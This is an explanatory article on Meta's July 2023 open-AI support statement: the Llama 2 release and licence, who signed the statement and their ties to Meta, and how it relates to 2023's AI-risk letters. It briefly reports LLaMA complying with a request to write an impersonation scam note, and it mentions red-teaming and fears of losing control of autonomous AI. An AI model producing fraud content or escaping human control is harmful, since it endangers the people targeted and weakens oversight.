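# The July 2023 "Statement of Support for Meta's Open Approach to Today's AI"

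## What did the statement say, and what was it endorsing?

The "Statement of Support for Meta's Open Approach to Today's AI" is a three-sentence declaration that Meta published in its online newsroom on 18 July 2023. It was part of the launch of Llama 2, a family of language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets them write and answer questions. Meta made the models available for download that day, subject to conditions. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reported the statement as part of Meta's effort to enlist allies.

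The text is 41 words long. It begins "We support an open innovation approach to AI." The second sentence says that "Responsible and open innovation gives us all a stake in the AI development process" and credits such innovation with "bringing visibility, scrutiny and trust to these technologies". The third is "Opening today's Llama models will let everyone benefit from this technology." Meta printed a long list of names and job titles underneath. The statement gives no supporting argument and makes no request to governments, so what the signatories were endorsing depends heavily on what Meta opened that day and on what terms.

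### Weights, open weights and open source

A trained language model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model without its maker's help. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further to change its behavior.

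Some companies keep their models' weights private. OpenAI did so with the models behind ChatGPT, which people could use only through a website or a programming interface that OpenAI controlled. This arrangement lets a company watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off. A company that releases an open-weight model lets the public download the weights, and it permanently gives up most of that control because nobody can recall the weights after release.

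"Open source" is a stricter term, borrowed from software. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition, reserves it for systems that anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose without asking permission. For AI, it also asks developers to publish their training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It set those AI requirements after Llama 2 launched in July 2023. On launch day, OpenUK (2023), a British non-profit for open technology, noted in a press release that the Initiative was still consulting on what open source should mean for AI. A model can be open-weight without being open source, as Llama 2 was.

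### The first LLaMA and its leak

Meta had been more cautious five months earlier. *Introducing LLaMA* (Meta, 2023), dated 24 February, presented four models of 7 to 65 billion parameters under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case. Meta said it set these limits to maintain "integrity" and prevent misuse.

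The arrangement lasted about a week. On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread quickly. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution argued that Meta had ended up with the worst of both approaches, because the model remained relatively closed to the general public but was "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worried that each widely distributed model gave somebody another chance to discover a dangerous capability. A Meta spokesperson defended the release strategy, saying it let the company "balance responsibility and openness". Both ideas reappear in the July statement as a pair of adjectives.

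The leak intensified an existing dispute over openness. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) reported that some researchers wanted outsiders to be able to test models for flaws and biases, while critics feared that public access would make manipulation by bad actors more likely. Supporters of openness could also point to the leaked model's effects, since OpenUK credited it with a dramatic increase in the pace of innovation among open-technology developers. Meta also counted more than 100,000 requests from researchers for access to the first LLaMA.

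### What Meta released on 18 July

Llama 2 came in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each had a basic version and a "Chat" version that Meta fine-tuned for conversation. *Llama 2*, the technical paper Meta published with the models (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), reports that Meta trained them on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 40% more than the first generation, and doubled the amount of text they could take into account at once. Meta supplied weights and starting code, and people could get the models from Meta or through Microsoft, Amazon and the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

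Meta disclosed much less about the training data. Touvron and colleagues describe it as a new mix of data from publicly available sources, excluding data from Meta's own products, and say they tried to remove certain sites that held a lot of personal information. They do not list the sources or the removed sites. Ars Technica reported that Abeba Birhane, a researcher at Mozilla, pointed out the omission on launch day.

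The statement's supporters were endorsing the release of Llama 2, a strong open model that was some way behind the best closed models in July 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, its largest version scored 68.9, close to the 70.0 of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but well short of GPT-4's 86.4. The gap was wider on HumanEval, a programming test, where Llama 2 scored 29.9, GPT-3.5 scored 48.1 and GPT-4 scored 67.0.

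### The licence

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets users run, copy, modify and redistribute the models for free, including for most commercial purposes. Willison (2023), in *Accessing Llama 2 from the command-line with the llm-replicate plugin*, called the permission for commercial use "a really big deal" because the ban on it had been the only drawback of the first release. He also noted two remaining limits.

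One applies to any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release date. Such a company must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse at its sole discretion. Fortune (2023) worked out that the relevant month was June 2023, while OpenUK took the figure as a limit that a growing service might one day reach. The wording favours Fortune's reading, because the test uses a company's size in one fixed month. A start-up that passes the threshold later is unaffected.

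The other limit, which applies to everyone, is that users may not use Llama 2 or any text it produces to improve another large language model, unless that model derives from Llama 2. For example, a developer could build a customer-service product on Llama 2 but could not use its answers to train a rival model.

Users also accept an acceptable use policy, which forbids uses including terrorism, malware, disinformation, military applications, weapons development, the operation of critical infrastructure and unlicensed professional advice. Anyone who breaks the terms can lose the licence and must then delete the models. Meta can enforce this only through the law, and only if it finds the offender, because it has no technical means of disabling a copy on somebody else's computer. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* rejected Meta's "open source" label because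 of restrictions like these.

### The three sentences

The first sentence is the most general and commits a signatory to the least. "Open innovation" has no fixed meaning in licensing, and could cover fully open-source software, a download with conditions attached, or a research partnership. An "open innovation approach" also does not have to be Meta's, although the statement's title connects the two. This wording left room for OpenUK to give its support in the statement's own words while explaining, in the same press release, that the Llama 2 licence would not meet the Open Source Definition and that nobody should officially describe it as open source. Its chief executive, Amanda Brock, still called backing the release "a no-brainer".

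The second sentence contains the nearest thing to an argument, which is that people outside the developing company get a stake in AI and their involvement brings "visibility, scrutiny and trust". A release provides these to different degrees. Llama 2 made more scrutiny possible, since outsiders could probe the model as long as they liked and alter it to see what changed. Visibility was partial, because Touvron and colleagues describe their fine-tuning and safety methods at length but do not identify the texts the model was trained on. Trust should depend on what the scrutiny finds, and outsiders who discover serious faults in a model have reason to trust it less.

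The word "responsible" restricts the claim further. The signatories attribute these benefits to innovation that is both responsible and open, but don't say what makes innovation responsible. For Meta, this included adversarial testing before release, a guide for developers and the acceptable use policy. A signatory might have had the same measures in mind, or stricter ones. Even an opponent of releasing powerful models could accept the sentence and still argue that a particular release was irresponsible.

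Only the third sentence is about an actual product. In it, the signatories predict that opening "today's Llama models" will "let everyone benefit". If "everyone" refers to who may use the models, it is false, given the 700 million clause. Read more loosely, it is defensible, since people can benefit from products that others build. The contrast Meta wanted is clearer in a remark in Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) that open models could benefit everyone, "not just a handful of big companies". The signatories do not weigh the benefits against possible harms or claim that the benefits would be larger.

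The word "today's" limits what the statement endorsed. It appears in the title and the third sentence, and Meta used it repeatedly in the launch announcement, writing of "today's AI models" and "today's large language models". The repetition looks deliberate. People who signed took no position on whether Meta should publish the weights of a far more capable system in 2025 or 2030. Meta also left itself free to change its approach. In September 2023 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a meeting convened by US senators, "We don't open source everything" (*Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, 2023). He called openness the responsible approach given "where the technology is now", but said that if systems came close to superintelligence, "these equities will shift and we'll reconsider this approach".

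The 41-word statement omits much of what people were arguing about in 2023. The signatories do not mention human extinction, which other public letters had raised that spring, or any other danger. They neither ask for regulation nor oppose it. They also do not mention future models or the licence, and they do not use the word "safe" or the phrase "open source", which Meta used freely elsewhere that day.

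### Meta's own case for openness

Meta (2023) made the safety argument in its launch announcement. It first made an economic case, that businesses and researchers would get tools too costly for them to build alone, and then added, "And we believe it's safer." Meta reasoned that once a model was open, many developers and researchers could stress-test it, find problems and solve them quickly as a community. Its own staff could also see how people used the model, learn from that and fix vulnerabilities in later versions.

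This is a familiar argument about software, and Meta supported it in the announcement by citing React and PyTorch, two programming tools it had published that became industry standards. The argument applies less well to language models. Most users of ordinary software have good reason to install a fix, but a person who wants a model for fraud has no reason to install a safer version and can keep the old weights indefinitely. The argument is stronger for accidental faults, such as bias or false answers, which users and developers both want fixed. Meta offered no measurements comparing the safety of open and closed releases, so the claim rested on analogy and the company's experience.

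Meta tested the models before release as well as relying on the community to check them. More than 350 people took part in "red teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Meta held back a fourth model, with 34 billion parameters, because there had not been time to red-team it sufficiently, according to Touvron and colleagues. That decision makes sense only if some of the checking has to happen before the weights are released. In their paper, they claim that open release will be a net benefit to society "when done safely", which is more careful than the claim in the announcement. They acknowledge that some users with bad intentions might seek help with misinformation, bioterrorism or cybercrime, and say that they tuned the models to avoid these topics.

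Meta's announcement also cited supporters, both companies and people, "across tech, academia, and policy". They included companies that had given early feedback on Llama 2, cloud providers that would offer it to customers, and research institutions working with Meta on safe deployment. Meta said they all believed in "an open innovation approach to today's AI technologies", which is a fair paraphrase of what the signatories had signed. Meta presented the belief that openness is safer only as its own view, and signing the statement did not by itself mean endorsing it.

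## Who signed it, and was Yann LeCun among them?

In August 2026, Meta's newsroom page listed 99 names under the statement. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 2 came out, is not one of them. He is also not on two earlier versions of the list that survive on blogs. More than half of those listed worked for companies or investment firms, and about one in six had a documented link to Meta or to the launch.

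### How the list grew

Two blogs copied Meta's post before Meta had finished adding names. The copy on Viewpoint Tech News has 87 names. The copy on Brand Story Now, a marketing blog, has 86, missing only Trevor Darrell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Both copies end with a line like those that website feeds add automatically, so software probably did the copying, and software is unlikely to drop one name from the middle of a list. Meta most likely added Darrell after Brand Story Now copied the post and before Viewpoint Tech News did. These early counts still depend on third-party blogs, and neither blog shows exactly when Meta's page had the list it copied.

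Meta later added 12 signatories and removed none. Eight worked for companies: Jonathan Abrahamson of Deutsche Telekom, Lan Guan of Accenture, Yukai Huang and Ke Li of DataOcean AI, Durga Malladi of Qualcomm, Vipul Ved Prakash of Together AI, Tony Xu of DoorDash and Matthew Zeiler of Clarifai. Two were academics, Daniel Castaño of the Universidad del Externado in Colombia and Zsolt Kira of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Fraser Kelton was a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital and had been head of product at OpenAI. Omar Sultan Al Olama was the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for artificial intelligence.

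Meta also corrected some entries. It changed "Edwin Chan" of Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, to Edwin Chen, and changed Garry Tan's title from partner at Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, to president and chief executive. Sherif Hashem was first listed as a professor at George Mason University and later as a senior member of IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Meta reworded the affiliations of four French academics, adding a fellowship at PRAIRIE, an AI institute in Paris, for two of them. These changes suggest that Meta put the list together quickly and then heard from some signatories, or people who knew them, who had read the page.

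A copy of Meta's Llama product page has another version of the list, which lacks seven of the 99 names. Anyone who gives a different total may have counted a different version.

### Who the signatories were

The table sorts people by the first affiliation that Meta printed beside their names, whatever else they did.

| Group | Early copy (87 names) | Later list (99 names) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 30 | 38 |
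| Universities and research bodies | 32 | 33 |
| Investment firms | 18 | 19 |
| Civil society, professional and trade associations | 7 | 8 |
| Government | 0 | 1 |

Academics slightly outnumbered company staff in the early copy, and Meta's additions reversed that. The civil society row grew only because Hashem's affiliation changed. Some other placements are debatable. Diane Greene counts as an academic because Meta listed her as "Chair Emeritus, MIT", although she co-founded the software company VMware and later ran Google's cloud division. Castaño was a founder as well as a professor. Reclassifying a few such people would not change the broad picture, in which companies and investors supplied 57 of the 99 names.

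The 19 investors who signed came from only nine firms. Seven were from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz: its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Guido Appenzeller, Matt Bornstein, Martin Casado, Marco Mascorro and Rajko Radovanovic. Three more were from Y Combinator, including its co-founder Paul Graham. Colleagues may each have thought the matter through, but seven signatures from one firm are less informative than seven from people with no connection to each other.

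The 38 company signatories were more spread out, across 33 businesses. Many of those businesses stood to gain from free models whether or not they dealt with Meta. Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Qualcomm make chips that customers can use to run downloaded models. Hugging Face, Together AI and Databricks sell tools or computing services to people who work with such models. Start-ups could build on Llama 2 without paying for every use, as they had to with OpenAI's models. The list therefore came largely from the side of the industry that open releases help, and nobody on it gave OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the main developers of closed models, as a current employer. These interests don't make the signatories insincere, and people who build with models for a living know something about their value.

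The academic group included well-known machine-learning researchers such as Sham Kakade of Harvard, Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin and Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon. It also included specialists in law, political science and public policy, so not all the academics who signed studied how language models work. Juliano Maranhão, for example, was a law professor in São Paulo and sat on a committee of AI experts advising the Brazilian Senate.

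Meta also sought signatories well beyond Silicon Valley. Fourteen worked in Africa and eight in Latin America, and several more came from India. Of the eight people from associations and civil society, four belonged to African groups: the Africa Digital Rights Hub, the Tanzanian branch of the Internet Society, Jamii Forums and CIPESA. The others came from IEEE, Hong Kong's and Pakistan's IT industry bodies and the Mexican Artificial Intelligence Society. Few institutions in these regions could have paid to train a model of Llama 2's size, so the promise that everyone would get a "stake" in AI mattered more in practice to them than to a Californian investor.

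Al Olama was the only serving member of a government. His country had its own interest in open-weight models, because a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi had released one, Falcon, a few weeks before Llama 2. Three other signatories had posts in the Emirates, including Xing, who was president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI.

### Ties to Meta

Three signatories, Andreessen, Xu and Drew Houston, the chief executive of Dropbox, were on Meta's board at the launch, though the list identifies them only by their own companies. Meta (2022) announced Xu's appointment in January 2022 and named the other two as existing directors. All three were still directors in the proxy statement that Meta (2024) sent shareholders before its annual meeting, which dates Andreessen's service from 2008, Houston's from 2020 and Xu's from 2022.

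In the proxy statement, Meta classed all three as independent directors, which means roughly that a director does not work for the company or have dealings with it that would compromise his oversight of management. This status does not make him a disinterested judge of the company's products, because he has a legal duty to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, and Llama 2 was one of Meta's most prominent projects.

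Three more had been Facebook executives before the company renamed itself Meta. Elliot Schrage ran communications and public policy, Dan Rose ran partnerships, and Sam Lessin was a vice-president for product. Of these six connections, the list shows only Schrage's, describing him as a "Former Facebook VP". Rose appears as chairman of Coatue Ventures and Lessin as founder of Slow Ventures.

The largest set of ties came from the launch of Llama 2. Ten days after the launch, Ahmad Al-Dahle (2023), Meta's vice-president for generative AI, published *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2*, which named 12 companies that were distributing or adopting the model. Thirteen signatories came from ten of these companies: Accenture, DoorDash, Dropbox, Hugging Face, IBM, Intel, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Shopify and Zoom, which had three. The other two companies, Microsoft and Amazon, had none.

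The directors, the former executives and the staff of those ten companies come to 17 people, counting each person once. Andreessen's six colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz would bring the total to 23, nearly a quarter of the list. These are minimum figures, which leave out business unrelated to Llama 2, such as the smart glasses Meta made with EssilorLuxottica, whose chairman, Francesco Milleri, signed. They also leave out later ties, such as Alexandr Wang's move to Meta after he signed as head of Scale AI.

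Meta did not hide its business partnerships, and a reader of its launch announcement would expect to find partners on the list. Its failure to disclose the board members' connection is harder to excuse, since a line beside each name would have been enough, and Meta included one for Schrage.

Even with the higher figure, about three quarters of the signatories had none of these ties, including most of the academics and all eight people from associations and civil society. Some of them may have had research grants or other links, but Meta printed only names and job titles.

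### What "signing" involved

Journalists treated the names as signatures. ITPro's *Meta’s Llama 2 is the ‘first’ free ChatGPT competitor* reported that high-ranking individuals had "signed a statement", and CryptoSlate's *Meta opens AI model up for commercial use with Llama 2* referred to dozens of signatures from industry. Meta published the text and the names without explaining how it had approached people, what they had agreed to or whether anyone had checked the names. There was no form for members of the public to add themselves. Meta appears to have compiled the list by invitation, which would make impostors unlikely.

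Other organisers were more explicit about how they verified signatories. Seven weeks earlier, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had published a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reports that signatories were verified "through email confirmation or personal contact". This is a modest check, but it gives readers a reason to believe that each person listed had confirmed their support, which readers of Meta's page have to take on trust.

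Some signatories themselves confirmed that they had signed. Defined.ai, which sells training data, issued a press release on launch day, *Defined.ai Partners with Meta to Launch Llama 2* (2023), announcing that it had signed. Its founder, Daniela Braga, is on the list. The timing means Meta had recruited her before it published the statement. Bill Higgins, an engineering director at IBM who also chaired its Open Innovation Community, said he had co-signed on IBM's behalf.

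Meta listed individuals with their job titles but left out the usual note that affiliations were for identification only. Higgins and Braga evidently thought they were speaking for their companies. Kakade was probably not speaking for Harvard, because professors normally sign such statements in their own names. So the list mixes corporate and personal endorsements, and Meta gave readers no way to tell them apart.

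Signing was also good publicity for a smaller business such as Defined.ai. In its announcement, the company called itself Meta's partner, presented its signature as part of a "partnership" and quoted Braga as "very proud to have our company logo next to all these tech giants". The logo presumably appeared in a separate display of corporate supporters, since the list under the statement consists of people. ITPro noted that Meta had named companies including Accenture, IBM, AMD and the Indian telecoms operator Jio as partners and supporters at launch. The two lists did not match, since nobody from Jio is among the 99 and Accenture's signatory was added later.

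OpenUK said in its press release that it was "joining many global organisations in the statement", and its board had backed the decision unanimously. Yet nobody appears on Meta's list as representing OpenUK, even in the version with 99 names. Meta may have wanted individuals rather than organisations, or somebody may have forgotten to add OpenUK. The 99 names are therefore not a complete record of those who endorsed the statement.

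### LeCun and the Mozilla statement

Yann LeCun is not on any version of the list of signatories. The list is alphabetical by surname, so he would come between Bernard Laurendeau, an Ethiopian consultant and payments executive, and Sam Lessin. ITPro and CryptoSlate did not mention LeCun when they reported the signatures.

LeCun supported the release, so doubts about it do not explain his absence. On launch day he posted on Twitter that Llama 2 was open source, that its licence allowed commercial use and that it would change the market for large language models. He was also about as closely identified with Meta's AI work as anyone except Zuckerberg. That September he told the US Senate's intelligence committee that he was a co-founder of FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, and worked on its research strategy and scientific leadership (LeCun, 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*).

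That position probably explains why he did not sign. Nobody on the list gave Meta as a current employer, and Zuckerberg is not on it either. When Meta introduced its supporters in the launch announcement, it said "It's not just Meta and Microsoft" that believed in wide access to AI models, and a signature from Meta's own chief scientist would not have supported that claim. If this explanation is right, Meta excluded employees but allowed directors to sign. Neither Meta nor LeCun appears to have given a reason.

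LeCun did sign a different statement a few months later, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox web browser. It came out around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. LeCun is 17th on the list of signatories, with Meta as his affiliation, and Joelle Pineau, also a research leader at Meta, is 55th. News outlets put his name first. DistilINFO reported that LeCun and 70 others had endorsed an open approach to AI, and Baseline wrote that he had "joined forces with over 70 other signatories". The statement has since reached 1,821 signatures.

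The Mozilla statement is longer than Meta's and makes claims that the July signatories did not. Its signatories acknowledged that malicious people could abuse openly available models, but replied that the same was true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the idea that only tight, proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. They asked for investment in independent research, in tools to help regulators monitor large AI systems, and in making it easier for new developers to enter the field. LeCun was making a similar complaint about concentrated power in his own name at the time. According to DistilINFO, he accused companies including OpenAI and DeepMind of trying to monopolise AI through "regulatory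 capture", meaning shaping the rules to suit themselves.

Of the 82 names Mozilla displays on the page for its statement, only two are also on Meta's list: Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face and John Borthwick of the investment firm Betaworks. Mozilla's full list of 1,821 may include more people who signed both. Mozilla's signatories included critics of the Llama 2 release, such as Abeba Birhane, who had objected to Meta's silence about its training data, and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, which had rejected Meta's use of the term "open source". They could sign beside LeCun because the Mozilla statement did not endorse any product and acknowledged that its supporters disagreed about how to release open models.

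Meta's statement is easy to confuse with Mozilla's. Both were public statements from 2023 that supported openness in AI and had many signatories. Meta published the first and employed LeCun, the most quoted signatory of the second. Anyone who remembers LeCun signing Meta's statement may be thinking of Mozilla's, though this is only a possibility, as no published account seems to credit him with signing Meta's.

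## Was it a reply to the letters warning of AI risk?

The statement was at most an indirect reply. It mentions no letter, and its three sentences fit better as an answer to two US senators who had criticised Meta over the LLaMA leak. But Meta published it seven weeks after the best-known warning of 2023, and a senior Meta executive was publicly dismissing such warnings that week.

### The two warnings

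The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, dated its pause letter 22 March 2023, and the press reported on it a week later. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) called on all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total has since reached 31,810.

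The pause letter barely mentions openness. The closest it comes is a request for ways to track "model leaks", perhaps because LLaMA's weights had leaked less than three weeks before. The signatories also said they did not want "a pause on AI development in general". Llama 2 scored well below GPT-4 on the standard tests, so Meta could have trained and released it during the pause without breaking the letter's terms.

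The extinction statement followed on 30 May. Its signatories called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not propose a law or a pause. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says the organisers wanted to make it easier to voice such concerns and to show how many experts shared them. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people initially signed. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI.

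Neither LeCun nor any senior Meta executive signed. The Decoder's *Existential risk* reported both absences on the day and noted that executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had signed. Some Meta staff disagreed with their leaders, or at least acted independently of them. The Center's longer list includes Felix Juefei Xu, a research scientist at Meta AI, and Angie French, a marketing-science director. Dallas Innovates' *Elon Musk, Other Tech Leaders Call for 6-Month Pause*, citing The Guardian, reported that Meta engineers had signed the pause letter.

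### A letter addressed to Meta

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and Republican who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. They wrote about spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment, and did not raise human extinction (U.S. Senate, 2023).

The senators accepted that openness could let outside researchers expose vulnerabilities and find fixes, and that closed development might leave a few companies in control of the field. But they argued that "at this stage of technology's development" a company could update and control a centralised model more effectively, whereas criminals would always have access to a released one. As an example, they said that when asked to write a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied.

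They also accused Meta of releasing LLaMA without any meaningful risk assessment and with much less documentation than OpenAI had supplied for GPT-4. They asked, among other questions, whether Meta had a policy on when a model should not be available to the public, and wanted answers by 15 June. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023) publicised the complaint that Meta's vetting and safeguards had been minimal.

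Meta's July launch addressed many of these criticisms. The company documented its safety testing at length, tuned the chat models to refuse dangerous requests and set rules for users. The statement can also be read as a reply to the senators. They had complained that LLaMA was available worldwide "without monitoring or oversight", and the signatories argued, in effect, that openness was a source of scrutiny.

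Meta had good commercial reasons to do this safety work for a product it was offering to businesses, so the fit does not prove intent. Meta also did not answer the senators publicly at the time. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, while experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Later that month, VentureBeat reported that Meta was preparing a commercial release despite the senators' inquiries.

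### The case for a reply

The statement's timing and form suggest that it may have been a reply. The Center for AI Safety had just attracted much attention with a very short statement signed by many prominent people, and Meta's was only 19 words longer. In the accompanying announcement, Meta claimed that openness made AI safer, which went against the view that only a few careful companies should hold powerful models. Ars Technica suggested at the time that Meta was trying to pre-empt criticism.

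Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, went further in a BBC radio interview on 19 July, the day after the launch. According to The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* (2023), he said that many "existential warnings" were about models that could think for themselves and reproduce, which did not yet exist. He said the models Meta was releasing fell far short of that and "in many ways they're quite stupid". Wendy Hall, who had co-chaired a British government review of AI, had compared the release to handing people a template for a nuclear bomb. Clegg called this "complete hyperbole" and added that companies were already open-sourcing models all the time. Fortune put the remark in the headline of a report by Taylor (2023).

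Meta did answer the warnings that week, through Clegg. His answer defended Llama 2 well but was a weak reply to the extinction statement, because many of its signatories were worried about systems that did not exist yet. The pause letter was harder for him to dismiss as a worry about future systems, since its signatories objected to a race already under way.

### The case against

The statement people signed contains none of Clegg's argument. The signatories named no letter, did not discuss extinction and limited their prediction to "today's Llama models". A list of supporters is also ordinary launch publicity, particularly when many of them are business partners, so Meta would have had a reason to assemble one even if nobody had written an open letter that spring.

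LeCun later gave a different account of why Meta opened Llama 2. In a post preserved in a dataset on Hugging Face, he wrote that the "groundswell of interest" in the first LLaMA and Meta's earlier open releases had convinced the company's leaders that the benefits of opening Llama 2 would overwhelmingly outweigh the risks. He was defending his employer, but the explanation fits the number of people who had asked for the first model.

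On 30 June, as Lincoln Daily News reported, LeCun and executives from a range of companies signed an open letter challenging the European Union's draft AI rules. Unlike that letter, Meta's statement had no clear target. Meta most likely wrote it to promote Llama 2 at a time when the warnings, especially the senators' criticism, had made reassurance useful.

### Could someone agree with both?

The texts do not contradict each other. A person can believe that the risk of extinction from AI deserves the same priority as the risk of nuclear war and also that Meta should release a model weaker than GPT-4. The first claim is mainly about future systems, and the second is about a product that people could test in July 2023.

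Lex Fridman, a research scientist at MIT and a popular podcaster, and Josh Wolfe, a co-founder of the investment firm Lux Capital, signed both Meta's statement and the Center for AI Safety's. None of the other 97 signatories of Meta's statement are among the hundreds of names in an October 2024 copy of the Center's list, though that copy may be incomplete. The list does not show when people signed, so either man could have signed Meta's statement first.

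Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, signed both Meta's statement and the pause letter. On 29 March, Alabama Public Radio's *An open letter signed by tech leaders, researchers proposes delaying AI development* (2023) introduced him as one of the letter's signatories. Stone did not agree with everything in the letter and was not worried about existential danger himself, but he thought the field was moving too quickly. His two signatures are easy to reconcile, since he could want the leading laboratories to slow down and still welcome the release of a model less advanced than theirs. Other people may also have signed both, since the pause letter had more than 31,000 signatures.

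Three people holding both positions is enough to show that the positions are compatible, but it is little evidence of how many others held both. Emad Mostaque is also a useful example, though he did not sign Meta's statement. He ran Stability AI, whose openly released image generator, Stable Diffusion, was the senators' main example of an open model that people had abused. He signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement.

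Both camps also worried about who would control AI. The pause letter's signatories wrote that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and the signatories of Meta's statement wanted everyone to have a stake in AI's development. As a remedy, the first group wanted regulators and outside auditors, while the second favored letting more people work with the models.

### The real disagreement over release

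Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory of the extinction statement, was one of the best-known opponents of releasing powerful models. In March 2023 he said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its technology openly, and that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise". *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) contrasts this with Meta's view that outside scrutiny makes models safer.

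Sutskever gave a more careful version in a talk at Stanford that April. In *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, Sutskever (2023) said the case for openness is that it stops power from concentrating among the people who build AI. He thought open-sourcing less capable models was "a great thing". But he asked the audience to imagine telling an AI to set up a biological research laboratory by itself, handling the paperwork, the rent, the hiring and the experiments. He argued that at some point, releasing such a system would be "obviously irresponsible".

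An interviewer asked whether this reasoning had led OpenAI to close its models. Sutskever replied that capabilities were "still not that high" and that the field was in a "competitive phase", and said safety would become the main reason for closing models later. By that standard, he had little basis for a safety objection to Llama 2. His position in April was close to the one Zuckerberg took in September, when he said Meta would reconsider openness as AI approached superintelligence, though neither man said how capable a model would have to be before it should be closed.

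The argument from scrutiny is about finding and fixing faults, so it does not settle where to draw the line. The laboratory in Sutskever's example is dangerous because the AI does exactly what its user wants, so there may be no fault to fix. Better testing could reveal that ability, but the developer could withhold the weights only if the testing came before release. The developer would also have to anticipate what other people could add through fine-tuning.

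### LeCun joins the two debates

In the autumn LeCun made the connection that the signatories of Meta's statement had not. On 24 October 2023 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 22 other experts published policy proposals. The Next Web's *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023) reported their call for companies and governments to do more for safety. According to VentureBeat, they wanted companies and governments to devote a third of their AI research budgets to safety. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks.

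Five days later, in a post that DailyAI reproduced, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" to capture AI regulation. He added that the person he was answering, along with Hinton and Bengio, was "giving ammunition" to lobbyists who wanted open research banned. That person was evidently Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, whose questions LeCun had been answering. The Decoder's *What is the real risk of AI moving forward* described the post as aimed at Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, but the fuller text in *Regulate Us!*, an online forum thread, mentions Russell only in a later line, as one of a few "singular-but-vocal exceptions" among academics who mostly favoured open research.

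LeCun argued that if people believed AI might kill everyone, governments would restrict research and development, starting with open models. A few companies in China and on the American west coast would then control the systems through which people got their information, with serious consequences for democracy and cultural diversity. He supported regulating finished products. He also thought the predictions of doom were wrong, but his warning about concentrated power did not depend on that, because even a well-founded fear could lead to a bad law.

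According to LeCun, Tegmark had objected that existential risk and open source were separate questions. He had a point about the underlying danger, since a company could lose control of a closed system too. A week after Llama 2 came out, Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, asked Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee how humans could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. That is difficult no matter who holds the model's weights.

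Hassabis rejected the accusation of regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. In NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*, he distinguished three risks: present harms such as deepfakes, misuse by bad actors, and the long-term problem of controlling very capable AI. Openness mattered most to misuse, which he called a question of "proliferation" and access. He wanted to discuss regulation before the dangers were imminent.

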